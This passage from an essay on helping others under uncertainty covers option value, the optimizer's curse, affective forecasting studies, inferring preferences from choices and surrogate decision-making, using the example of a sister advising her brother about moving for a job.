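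Ana might instead make two smaller enquiries, for instance by checking the new employer's accounts and by asking one of her brother's friends how he copes with being alone. For choices of this form, *Additivity of Information Value in Two-Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives conditions under which learning about two independent risks is worth more than the sum of learning about each. Ana's case can meet them. Suppose the enquiries concern independent parts of the outcome and each alone would give her a forecast with r = 0.3. Together they give r = √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42. With m = −0.5, making both enquiries yields a gain of 0.025, about twice the 0.012 that the two separate gains add up to. If she assessed each enquiry by itself, she might drop both when she should have made both. With m = 0, making both yields 0.169, which is less than the sum of the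 separate gains of 0.120 each, so the second enquiry adds less than the first.

### Decisions that can't be undone

Suppose her brother can't come back after moving, because he would have to give up his old job and a cheap flat. On the first set of figures for his move, he has a 75% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 20, which averages 2.5. If the company would hold the new job for a year, and he would know by then whether it was going to prosper, he could move only if it was. His average gain would then be 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so keeping his options open is worth 5 points.

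Economists call this *option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out for a tract of land that an owner may develop now, develop later or preserve. Once developed, the land stays developed. Option value is the difference between two averages:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. In the first term the owner chooses after learning the facts, and in the second she chooses using only averages. The difference can't be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher shows that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of when a firm should build a factory contains the same quantity, and he admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left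 it out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

According to the formula, going now is better for Ana's brother only if the extra year in the new city is worth more than 5 points to him. If he considered only averages, he would go now for any extra benefit above zero. An irreversible step therefore has to offer more benefit than a reversible one to be worth taking, even when the forecast is the same.

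Waiting has this value only if he would learn something from it. He might learn in a year at home whether the company is solvent, but not whether he will be lonely four hundred miles away. And if the employer wants an answer by Friday, turning the job down is irreversible too. In either case, Ana may help him most by making the move easier to reverse. If she keeps a room free for him, so that a failed move leaves him 4 points worse off instead of 20, the average gain from going now rises from 2.5 to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 6.5, and she doesn't have to predict whether the company will fail. A surgeon needs a better forecast than an adviser does because a patient's death cannot be reversed.

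### The optimizer's curse

So far Ana has weighed one action against doing nothing. She might also compare several plans and choose the one with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that she should then expect the chosen plan to do worse than she estimated, even if each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The plan probably ranks first partly because she overestimated its value.

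Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof about a planner who chooses the plan with the highest estimated value. First, her estimate for the chosen plan is at least as high as her estimate for the plan that is really best, or she would have chosen that one. Second, the chosen plan's true value is no higher than the best plan's. She therefore overestimates the chosen plan by at least as much as she overestimates the best one. Since her error on the best plan averages zero, her average error on the chosen plan is either zero or an overestimate.

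If the plans are all equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimate for the plan that looks best exceeds its true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two plans, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. If Ana's errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, her favourite of ten plans would on average be about 15 points worse than she thinks.

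Real differences between the plans reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to their simulation. With three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. Errors that all the plans share do less damage. If Ana overrates the new city, every plan that involves moving there looks too good by a similar amount, so her choice among those plans suffers little, although her choice between moving and staying still suffers.

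Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that a person subject to the curse may be making good decisions and merely expecting too much from them. He and two colleagues found the same over-optimism in a long series of two-way choices, like the model's choice between acting and not acting. Suppose that m = 0 and Ana starts from unbiased estimates. For these to correlate only 0.3 with the truth, their errors must be about three times as large as the real differences between cases. When an estimate favours acting, she expects a gain of 2.66 units on average, but acting delivers 0.24. She is right to act, and people gain from it, but anyone who compares her estimates with the results will find a long record of disappointment. The sceptic can't take that record as proof that her forecasts were useless.

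Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. In the normal model this means pulling the estimate towards the average:

adjusted estimate = m + r²(estimate − m)

Ana should keep only 9% of her estimate's distance from the average if r = 0.3, and 36% if r = 0.6. When m = 0, this shrinks her estimate without changing whether she acts, unless acting has a downside she hasn't counted. When m = −0.5, it often reverses her decision. An estimate of +3 shrinks to −0.185 if r is 0.3, so she should leave the person alone, and to +0.76 if r is 0.6, so she should act. With the same m, a helper with r = 0.3 who acted whenever her unshrunk, unbiased estimate was positive would lose an average of 0.10 per case.

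Shrinking can also change the order of the plans when some estimates are rougher than others. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine have very rough labels, ranging from 36 to 60, but each holds 45 coins. The box marked 50 is therefore a better choice than the one marked 60. Ana's boldest plan for her brother may be like the box marked 60. If she knows little about how such plans turn out, she is more likely to greatly overestimate its benefit than that of a plan to visit him every month.

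Ben-Haim's practical objection to the remedy is that it is unclear where the probabilities would come from. To shrink an estimate, Ana must know the average to shrink it towards and how large her errors usually are. She could use the average for people who move for work, for people who move at a sister's urging, or for homesick people who move anywhere, and some of these averages may be positive and others negative. But taking her estimates at face value doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that they contain no error, which she knows is false.

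### Where the normal model misleads

A normal distribution makes extreme outcomes very rare, but attempts to help can, in rare cases, do terrible harm. Suppose that m = 0 and r = 0.3, but that acting also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss of 30 units, which the forecast leaves out. That risk adds an average loss of 0.3 units each time she acts, which is more than the average gain of 0.24 from using her forecast. She would be right about the ordinary effects more often than not, but would still do harm on balance. A correlation estimated from a few dozen ordinary cases may not reflect such a danger.

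The model also uses the same accuracy for every case. In life, r may be high mostly because the sample includes many easy cases, such as predicting that food will help a starving man. But Ana doesn't deliberate about easy cases, because habit or common sense settles them. Her brother is undecided, which suggests that the considerations he knows about are fairly evenly balanced. Her accuracy in cases like his could be well below her accuracy over all the help she gives.

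The arithmetic covers only the people whose gains and losses Ana has included, and some effects on everyone else may be too distant for her to foresee. To use it, she also needs to know m and r, at least roughly. She would have to look at how often people who made such forecasts, for themselves or for others, turned out to be right, because she can't learn either number by thinking harder about her brother.

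## Predicting what will be good for oneself

Ana's brother also has to make a forecast before he answers the employer, and he has some advantages over her. He remembers how he felt the last time he lived alone, and he knows how he feels about his present job on a Sunday evening. Ana knows only what he has told her or let her see. He also lives with the results of his choices, so he gets feedback on them that nobody else does. Someone who has eaten sushi a dozen times can tell from experience whether he will like it tonight. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, a study of how happy people expect eating to make them, notes that people are generally good at predicting whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant.

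He can also change course. If he moves and finds the evenings long, he will notice before Ana does, and he can join a choir or come home. This limits the harm if his forecast is wrong, as would the room that Ana might keep free for him, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

These advantages help him less with the job offer than with dinner. He will make a move like this only a few times in his life, and whichever city he chooses, he will never find out how his life would have gone in the other. Even plenty of experience may not teach him much. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them even when similar past events affected them less than they had predicted. One explanation is that people remember extreme occasions more easily and so give them too much weight when making predictions.

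### Breakups, tenure and an election

An *affective forecast* is a prediction of how someone will feel after an event. Psychologists test these forecasts by comparing them with how people report feeling afterwards. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports such comparisons for three kinds of setback and their happy counterparts. People rated their actual or predicted general happiness from 1 to 7.

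| | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a breakup | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Six months into a new relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Up to 5 years after failing to get tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Up to 5 years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 6 to 10 years after failing to get tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| 6 to 10 years after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| One month after one's candidate lost | 4.07 | 5.33 |
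| One month after one's candidate won | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The tenure study is the best known. Thirty-three assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin predicted how happy they would be if they got a permanent post, and if they didn't. They expected the difference to be about 2.5 points over the first five years. Among former assistant professors who had already received their decision, the difference was about half a point. The forecasters knew that they would get over a rejection, and their predictions for the second five years were about right, but they expected recovery to take much longer than it did.

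The figure of 4.71 is unreliable because only seven of the people who reported on their lives had failed to get tenure within the previous five years. The study also compared one group's forecasts with another group's feelings. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the professors who most dreaded rejection may have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who were rejected may have been those who minded least. The breakup study has the same problem, because its forecasts came from students who had never been through a breakup.

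The election study followed the same people over time, starting with voters leaving a polling station in 1994. They predicted how they would feel a month after either candidate for governor of Texas won. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but a month later they rated it 5.33. The researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters by telephone for the follow-up.

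The errors in the three studies were much larger for bad events than for good ones. The professors overestimated the early joy of tenure, but the students correctly predicted how happy a relationship would make them, and the winning voters' predictions were roughly right too.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

One reason for such errors is *focalism*, concentrating on the event and forgetting what else will be going on. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the example of someone who looks forward to a beach sunset without thinking of the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. Ana's brother may picture an empty flat in a strange city and leave out his work, his new colleagues and the football on television. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment with college football fans, who overestimated how much a win or a defeat would affect their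 happiness because they expected to think about the game more than they did. The error shrank but didn't disappear when the fans first wrote out how they would spend the days after the game.

People also neglect how they will adapt. Gilbert and colleagues use the term *psychological immune system* for the ways people explain away bad news, such as deciding they never really wanted a job they didn't get. Before the election, the Richards voters rated Bush's promise as a governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to think the same if he won. A month after his victory they rated him at 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. People seem not to notice themselves doing this, which would explain why they don't allow for it in their forecasts. Gilbert and colleagues argue that it may stop working if people do notice.

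To test the idea, the researchers gave students an unflattering personality assessment. They told some students that it came from a computer program, which made it easy to dismiss, and others that it came from a team of skilled clinicians. A separate group only predicted how they would feel. In this and similar experiments, people who made predictions expected to feel just as bad for just as long whether or not the bad news was easy to explain away.

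A third error is *projection bias*, which Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defines as exaggerating how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. A simple way to write it is

predicted value = (1 − α) × value given future tastes + α × value given present tastes

where α runs from 0 for someone with no bias to 1 for someone who can't imagine feeling any different. Suppose that a year from now the brother would rate living in the new city 5 points above staying. Tonight, after a happy dinner with his old friends, he would rate it 20 points below. If α is 0.4, he predicts 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5, and he turns down a move that would have been good for him. After a quarrel with his boss, the same bias could talk him into a bad one.

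### What the questions measured

In most studies of affective forecasting, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they report how happy they are in general, and the researchers don't mention the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people who have just imagined an election defeat take the prediction question to mean how they will feel when they think about the defeat. If so, they predict one thing and report another, and some of the apparent error comes from the procedure.

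They tested this with 394 American students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in 2008. Three weeks before the election, half of the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on a nine-point scale either way, and McCain's supporters predicted about 3.

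After the election, the accuracy of students' predictions depended heavily on how the question was worded. Students who reported their general happiness had overestimated the effect of the result, by about half a standard deviation among Obama's supporters and nearly one and a half among McCain's. Among students who reported how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had been almost exactly right, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for general happiness. The first correlation is high largely because one camp correctly expected to be delighted and the other correctly expected to be miserable, which takes little self-knowledge to foresee.

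In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Before an exam, students predicted how happy they would be in general in the week after getting their grade. Some first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Those who had answered only the usual question had underestimated their happiness by 1.94 points out of 9. Among those who had also answered the extra questions, the error was 0.63 points. Clarifying the question therefore removed about two-thirds of the error.

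Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies and found much larger errors when people reported their general happiness after a delay than when they reported their feelings about the event or reported straight away. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, two psychologists who had worked on the original tenure study, disputed the analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). The *impact bias* is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert argued that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their conclusion, misclassified others, combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and recorded some results the wrong way round.

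The estimates depend on these decisions. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) gives both sides' estimates for people who reported their feelings about the event itself. When people reported after a delay, the average overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations by the original count and 0.53 by Wilson and Gilbert's. When they reported at once, it was −0.01 by the original count and 0.50 by Wilson and Gilbert's, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Each estimate rests on about seven studies, so recoding a few of them could change the result this much.

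One disagreement was over what counts as "at once", and Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment on this. People read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story, giving an average of 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the story itself. Those who reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, and the difference from the predictions could have been chance. The average was 3.41 for those who first answered a few questions about how well written the story was, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. The predictions were fairly accurate for how people felt right after reading, but the feeling began to fade within minutes.

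Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event itself, which is the more important question for some choices. Someone deciding whether to go to a concert cares mostly about the concert itself, while someone deciding where to live cares about ordinary days, on most of which he won't think about having moved. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their moods before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, their everyday moods were no different from before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when the researchers asked about the attacks.

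The same misunderstanding may happen outside these experiments. If Ana's brother asks himself how he would feel about leaving his friends behind, his answer may well describe how he would feel while missing them. That answer could be an accurate forecast of those moments, and he would go wrong only if he took it as a forecast of his life in the new city.

### Levels and rankings

Someone can be wrong about how good they will feel and still be right about which day will be better. Suppose a man usually rates his mood at 50 out of 100, predicts 80 for Saturday and then reports 60. He overestimated by 20 points but correctly predicted that Saturday would be better than usual. Psychologists call getting the level right *absolute accuracy* and getting the comparison right *relative accuracy*. A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling found that forecasts tend to be poor in absolute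 terms and better in relative ones. The average correlation between predicted and experienced feelings was 0.28 across 16 studies.

To choose well, a person often only needs to rank the options correctly. Like Ana, her brother could overrate both cities equally and still pick the right one. He could also exaggerate every difference by half and still choose correctly, even if he were weighing uncertain outcomes by their chances. He would need to know how happy he would actually be in each city if he had to trade his happiness against something he measures separately, such as the salary he would give up to stay near his friends.

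A correlation of 0.28 is close to that of the weak forecast in the model of Ana's choices, which led her to pick the better option about 60% of the time. But a correlation across people would be positive if cheerful people expected to be happy and were, even if none of them could tell which of two jobs would make them happier. Comparing many forecasts by the same person is a better test of how well people can choose between options.

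*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests. In the first, 209 adults in Australia spent a week predicting each evening how they would feel the next day. When people predicted a better day than was usual for them, they tended to have one. The published figures imply that predictions correlated with people's ratings of the whole day, made the following evening, at roughly 0.3 for positive feelings and 0.25 for negative ones. If predictions and ratings both follow a bell curve, the day with the better forecast would turn out to be the better of two days about 60% of the time. In the second study, 69 people began each day by naming the event they were least looking forward to and predicting how it would make them feel. The implied correlation was nearly 0.5, so the event with the worse forecast would turn out to be the worse of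 two such events about two times in three.

People predicted the level of their feelings on a single day with only small errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated their positive feelings by 2 or 3 points. They overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points compared with ratings they made during the day, but not at all compared with their rating that evening. Over a whole week, the overestimate of negative feelings rose to 16 points compared with ratings made at the time, and 8 points compared with people's own summary at the end. However, none of these people was choosing between cities, and each rated only the days that actually happened.

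Findings in other recent work are mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate forecasts. It also notes that two-thirds of the articles in two earlier meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words like "error" or "bias" in their titles. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* includes a meta-analysis that compares forecasts of life-changing experiences with other forecasts. It describes the impact bias as debated and doesn't try to settle the debate.

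If people exaggerate bad outcomes more than good ones, they can choose the worse option. On the first set of figures for the brother's move, moving was slightly better on average. If he is right about how good a successful move would be but expects a failed one to leave him at 10 points instead of 30, he is using the second set, and he stays. The studies of breakups, tenure and the election suggest that people make this sort of mistake. But in two experiments in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, with 42 and 96 participants, people overestimated both how good they would feel if someone accepted their offer and how bad they would feel if someone rejected it, and the error was slightly larger for acceptance. If the same were true of the job offer, the two errors might roughly cancel out or even favour moving.

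### Choosing and experiencing

All these comparisons need a measure of how people really felt, and the diary study shows that whether a forecast counts as mistaken can depend on which measure is used. People's forecasts of their negative feelings matched the ratings they made in the evening but were higher than the ratings they made during the day. Similarly, people expect and remember stronger feelings from holidays, both good and bad, than they report while they are away.

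The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts, from *decision utility*, which is the weight a person gives to an outcome when choosing. The two can differ even when someone has just been through both options. In an experiment that Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues published in 1993, people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree but was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about two-thirds picked the longer one.

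The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, so it had lower experienced utility, but it ended less painfully. People tend to judge a past experience by its worst moment and its end, and to give little weight to how long it lasted. Private information and recent feedback didn't protect the participants, because they chose by what they remembered. A hedonist who counts every moment would have to say that most of them chose wrongly. A desire theorist could reply that they weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone may care more about having a milder memory than about 30 seconds of discomfort.

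The difference also affects how to read a person's choices. The standard way to measure how much someone values different outcomes is to find what chance of success he would accept, which measures decision utility. If Ana's brother overestimates how long a failed move would hurt, he will demand a better chance of success before he agrees to go, and the method will overstate how bad a failed move would be for him to live through.

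## Predicting what will be good for someone else

John Stuart Mill would have let Ana give her opinion, but he would have expected her brother to be the better judge. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that society shouldn't overrule an adult in matters that concern only himself, partly because outsiders know too little. He says that even ordinary people have means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" those of anyone else. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may misapply even when true. Mill also thinks an outsider's interest in another adult's welfare is trifling compared with that adult's own, except where there is a strong personal attachment.

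Ana has such an attachment, and Mill thinks people should advise one another even when the advice is unwelcome, so he would not object to her urging her brother to go. But if Mill is right that people know their own situation much better than others do, she should give her own forecast much less weight than her brother's. Her brother also gets feedback on his choices that she doesn't. The size of these advantages depends on what a helper can find out beforehand, what she learns afterwards and how hard she tries.

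### Reading aims from behaviour

People can often see what someone else is trying to do. In *Deciding how to help*, Gureckis discusses an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which an adult with his arms full of books bumps into a closed cabinet. Children of about 18 months opened the doors for him, but they helped much less in a few other scenes, such as one involving a rake. Sophie Bridgers and Hyowon Gweon suggest that in those scenes the children wanted to help but had trouble working out what to do.

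For less visible aims, Wilson starts from her own case. Her life goes better when she is warm, has interesting company and does work she finds meaningful, and she infers that the same is true of other people to the extent that they resemble her. She tries to recognise how they differ from her, though she grants that much of their inner lives is hidden. Ana can reason this way about loneliness, but it helps her less in judging how much loneliness a better career is worth to her brother, because people differ on that.

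She could look at what he has chosen in the past. A standard model for this assumes that people usually choose what they value more, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(βU)

U is the value of an option to the person, and β is how reliably he picks the better one. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and when β is large he almost always takes the best option. Suppose that when Ana's brother can either see his friends or work overtime on a Friday, he sees his friends three times as often as he works. When he can either see his friends or stay in, he sees them nine times as often as he stays in. Then β times the difference in value is ln 3, or 1.1, for friends over overtime, and ln 9, or 2.2, for friends over staying in. If β is the same on both kinds of evening, the second difference in value is twice the first. Ana can therefore use his occasional lapses to estimate how far apart the options are in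 value, which she couldn't learn from a ranking alone.

The data don't determine β. With β = 1 the differences are 1.1 and 2.2, with β = 0.1 they are 11 and 22, and with β = −1 they are −1.1 and −2.2. All three values fit his Fridays exactly as well, although β = −1 seems absurd because it would mean that he likes staying in best and regularly chooses what he likes least.

### Why choices can't separate values from mistakes

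*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem isn't limited to this formula. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any observer. It describes a person as a set of values and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour.

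Suppose Ana knew what her brother would do in every possible situation. She still couldn't rule out any set of values from his behaviour alone, because for any values there is some planner, or rule for getting from values to behaviour, that produces exactly what he does. One such planner ignores the values and simply produces the behaviour. So whatever Ana does for him, some set of values fits everything she has observed and makes her actions fall short of the best possible by at least half of the worst shortfall anyone could produce.

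Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Some of the simplest pairs are ridiculous. Her brother might value nothing and merely behave as he does, value each thing he does at the moment he does it and never make a mistake, or hate everything he does and always pick the worst option. A sensible account of him, with real goals and ordinary human failings, takes a longer program than any of these. Reversing all the values in that account also gives one that is about equally simple, because it only needs a planner that reverses them back. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is shortest, and computer scientists haven't settled what counts as reasonable.

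The ridiculous accounts imply opposite actions for Ana. If he never errs, she should applaud whatever he decides about the job, and if he always errs, she should talk him out of it. Asking him doesn't resolve this by itself, because talking is behaviour too. She resolves it by assuming that he mostly means what he says, that he would rather not be lonely, and that his decisions in a temper count for less than his decisions the next morning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

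This is less damaging to Ana than it sounds, since she and her brother grew up in the same house and probably make much the same assumptions. It also affects her brother. When he looks back on three years of Fridays, he can't tell from what he did whether he stayed near his friends because he loves their company or because he was afraid to leave. But he also remembers how he felt, which is evidence Ana lacks unless he describes it to her.

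### What families know about patients

Medicine provides the largest body of evidence on how well people know what those close to them want. When a patient isn't capable of making treatment decisions, doctors in most American states turn to a *surrogate*, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by describing an illness to each person separately. The patient says which treatments he would want, and the surrogate guesses his answers.

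Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers, mostly about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75%.

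These percentages overstate what surrogates know about the patient in particular, because many treatments are ones that nearly everybody wants or nearly everybody refuses. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs who considered what to do after a stroke. In the first three scenarios, a stranger who knew only what most patients want would have beaten the surrogates:

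| Choice | Surrogates right | Stranger who always guesses the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

A statistic called *kappa* allows for this by comparing the agreement with what would arise if surrogates gave the same mix of answers at random:

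kappa = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

When the choice was between the drug and no treatment, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to the drug. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18 despite 96% actual agreement. In the study's fourth scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

Shalowitz and colleagues deliberately made a similar comparison, using a crude rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. On the scenarios to which they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Families may still know a good deal about the patient that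 the rule leaves out, but lose the accuracy this adds by misjudging how to use that knowledge.

There is some evidence that surrogates, who make medical decisions on a patient's behalf, often guess that the patient wants what they would want themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may also come from a different attitude to risk rather than from misreading what their partner wants.

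People can be confident that they know their partner's wishes and still misjudge many of them. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over, whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of 11 aspects of dying, and correctly judged whether an aspect was important to their partner on 8.6. Only 7.5% misjudged whether living without pain mattered to their partner, but 41.8% misjudged whether choosing the place of death did. They did best at predicting whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely, which 81% got right. But about 95% of the people in the sample would refuse it, so a stranger who guessed that everyone would refuse would have been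 right more often. More confident people were slightly more accurate. Those who claimed to know their partner's general wishes very well got 0.66 more exact answers out of 11 than those who admitted that they didn't.

All these studies treat the patient's own answer as correct, but Mill's comparison also depends on how well the patient predicts what he will want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could have predicted. This figure isn't directly comparable to the surrogates' 32% error rate, because a patient who changes his mind about one treatment may not change it about others. But it does mean that the patient's advantage over his family is smaller than the surrogate studies suggest.

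### Asking and imagining

People often try to understand someone better by imagining themselves in that person's position. *Perspective Mistaking* (Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether this works. Some participants were told to take another person's perspective before judging, for instance, whether a smile was genuine, whether somebody was lying, or which activities their spouse would prefer. Most people who heard about the tasks in advance expected the instruction to help, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it overall. Participants who followed it relied less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, some participants got the other person's perspective by talking to them, and their accuracy improved.

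The surrogate studies appear to contradict this, because Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made surrogates no more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy, and one of 60 pairs in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about his values. I suspect much depends on what the conversation covers. A couple can agree that neither wants to be a burden without discussing resuscitation. If Ana asks her brother whether he is happy, she may learn very little about the job, so she would do better to ask what he would miss on an ordinary weekday.

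### Learning what helps

Ana will also learn less than her brother from what happens next. A guest knows at once that a meal is bad but usually tells the cook it was delicious. Helpers often leave before the effects of their help appear, and people thank them out of politeness.

People may keep misjudging the effects of small kindnesses partly because they get poor feedback. In *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way* (2023), Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley had people perform kind acts, such as giving a stranger in a park a cup of hot chocolate, and predict how the recipient would feel. Recipients consistently reported feeling better than the givers had expected. Kumar and Epley attribute part of the error to givers judging the act mainly by the thing they gave, while recipients also responded to the warmth of the gesture.

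The givers correctly predicted that their kindness would do good, but they underestimated how much. This error does no harm when a kindness takes no time, but someone who has to weigh it against her time will do too little of it. Ana may similarly underestimate how much a phone call would mean to her brother. The finding doesn't justify urging him to move, though, because it concerns a cup of chocolate, which required nothing of the person who received it.

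In *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Prosocial Learning and Links to Empathy* (2016), Patricia Lockwood and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between symbols, some of which were more likely than others to bring a reward. The reward went to the participant in some rounds, to another person in others, and to nobody in the rest. Participants learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves, even though they got equal feedback in both cases. More empathic participants learned faster when the reward went to the other person.

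The stored-value model gives an idea of how much difference slower learning makes. In the example of Ana's advice, the stored value reaches 6.7 after five occasions if the learning rate α is 0.2, but only 4.1 if α is 0.1. (These rates are invented; Lockwood and colleagues estimated their own.) Participants could see the results in every round, so the lag comes from how they used the information, and Mill's remark about motive seems a fair description of it. He would expect people to lag less when learning what is good for a brother or sister than for a stranger in a laboratory, and the link with empathy gives that some support.

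### When a stranger knows better

Mill's general presumptions are more useful than he allowed. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only a rating from a woman who had just been on a date with him. The women who saw the rating made errors about half as large. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them, had the same result. Participants expected information about the event itself to help them more.

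The first experiment included only 25 dates, and both experiments asked students to predict brief experiences that most students probably react to in similar ways. A stranger's report should be less useful when tastes differ widely. The people who moved to the new city and are glad they did may also be unlike Ana's brother, since he might have moved years ago if he were like them.

Participants in these experiments predicted their own feelings, not anyone else's, and their accuracy depended on whether they worked from a description or from the experience of someone like them. But a sister can get that kind of report as easily as the person himself. If Ana hears from three people of her brother's age who took jobs at the same company, while he spends the week picturing his empty flat, her forecast could well be better than his.

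Other people also have an advantage in judging traits that a person has reasons to flatter himself about. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, with how they behaved in a series of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where most people would like to think well of themselves. All three groups judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well.

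Deadlines show a similar pattern. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 55. People who predicted how long others would take didn't share this optimism. The students were thinking about their plans. The optimism disappeared when the researchers made people connect their predictions with how long similar tasks had taken them before. If Ana's brother tells her that he'll join a choir in his first month, her prediction may be better than his because she remembers what happened with the gym.

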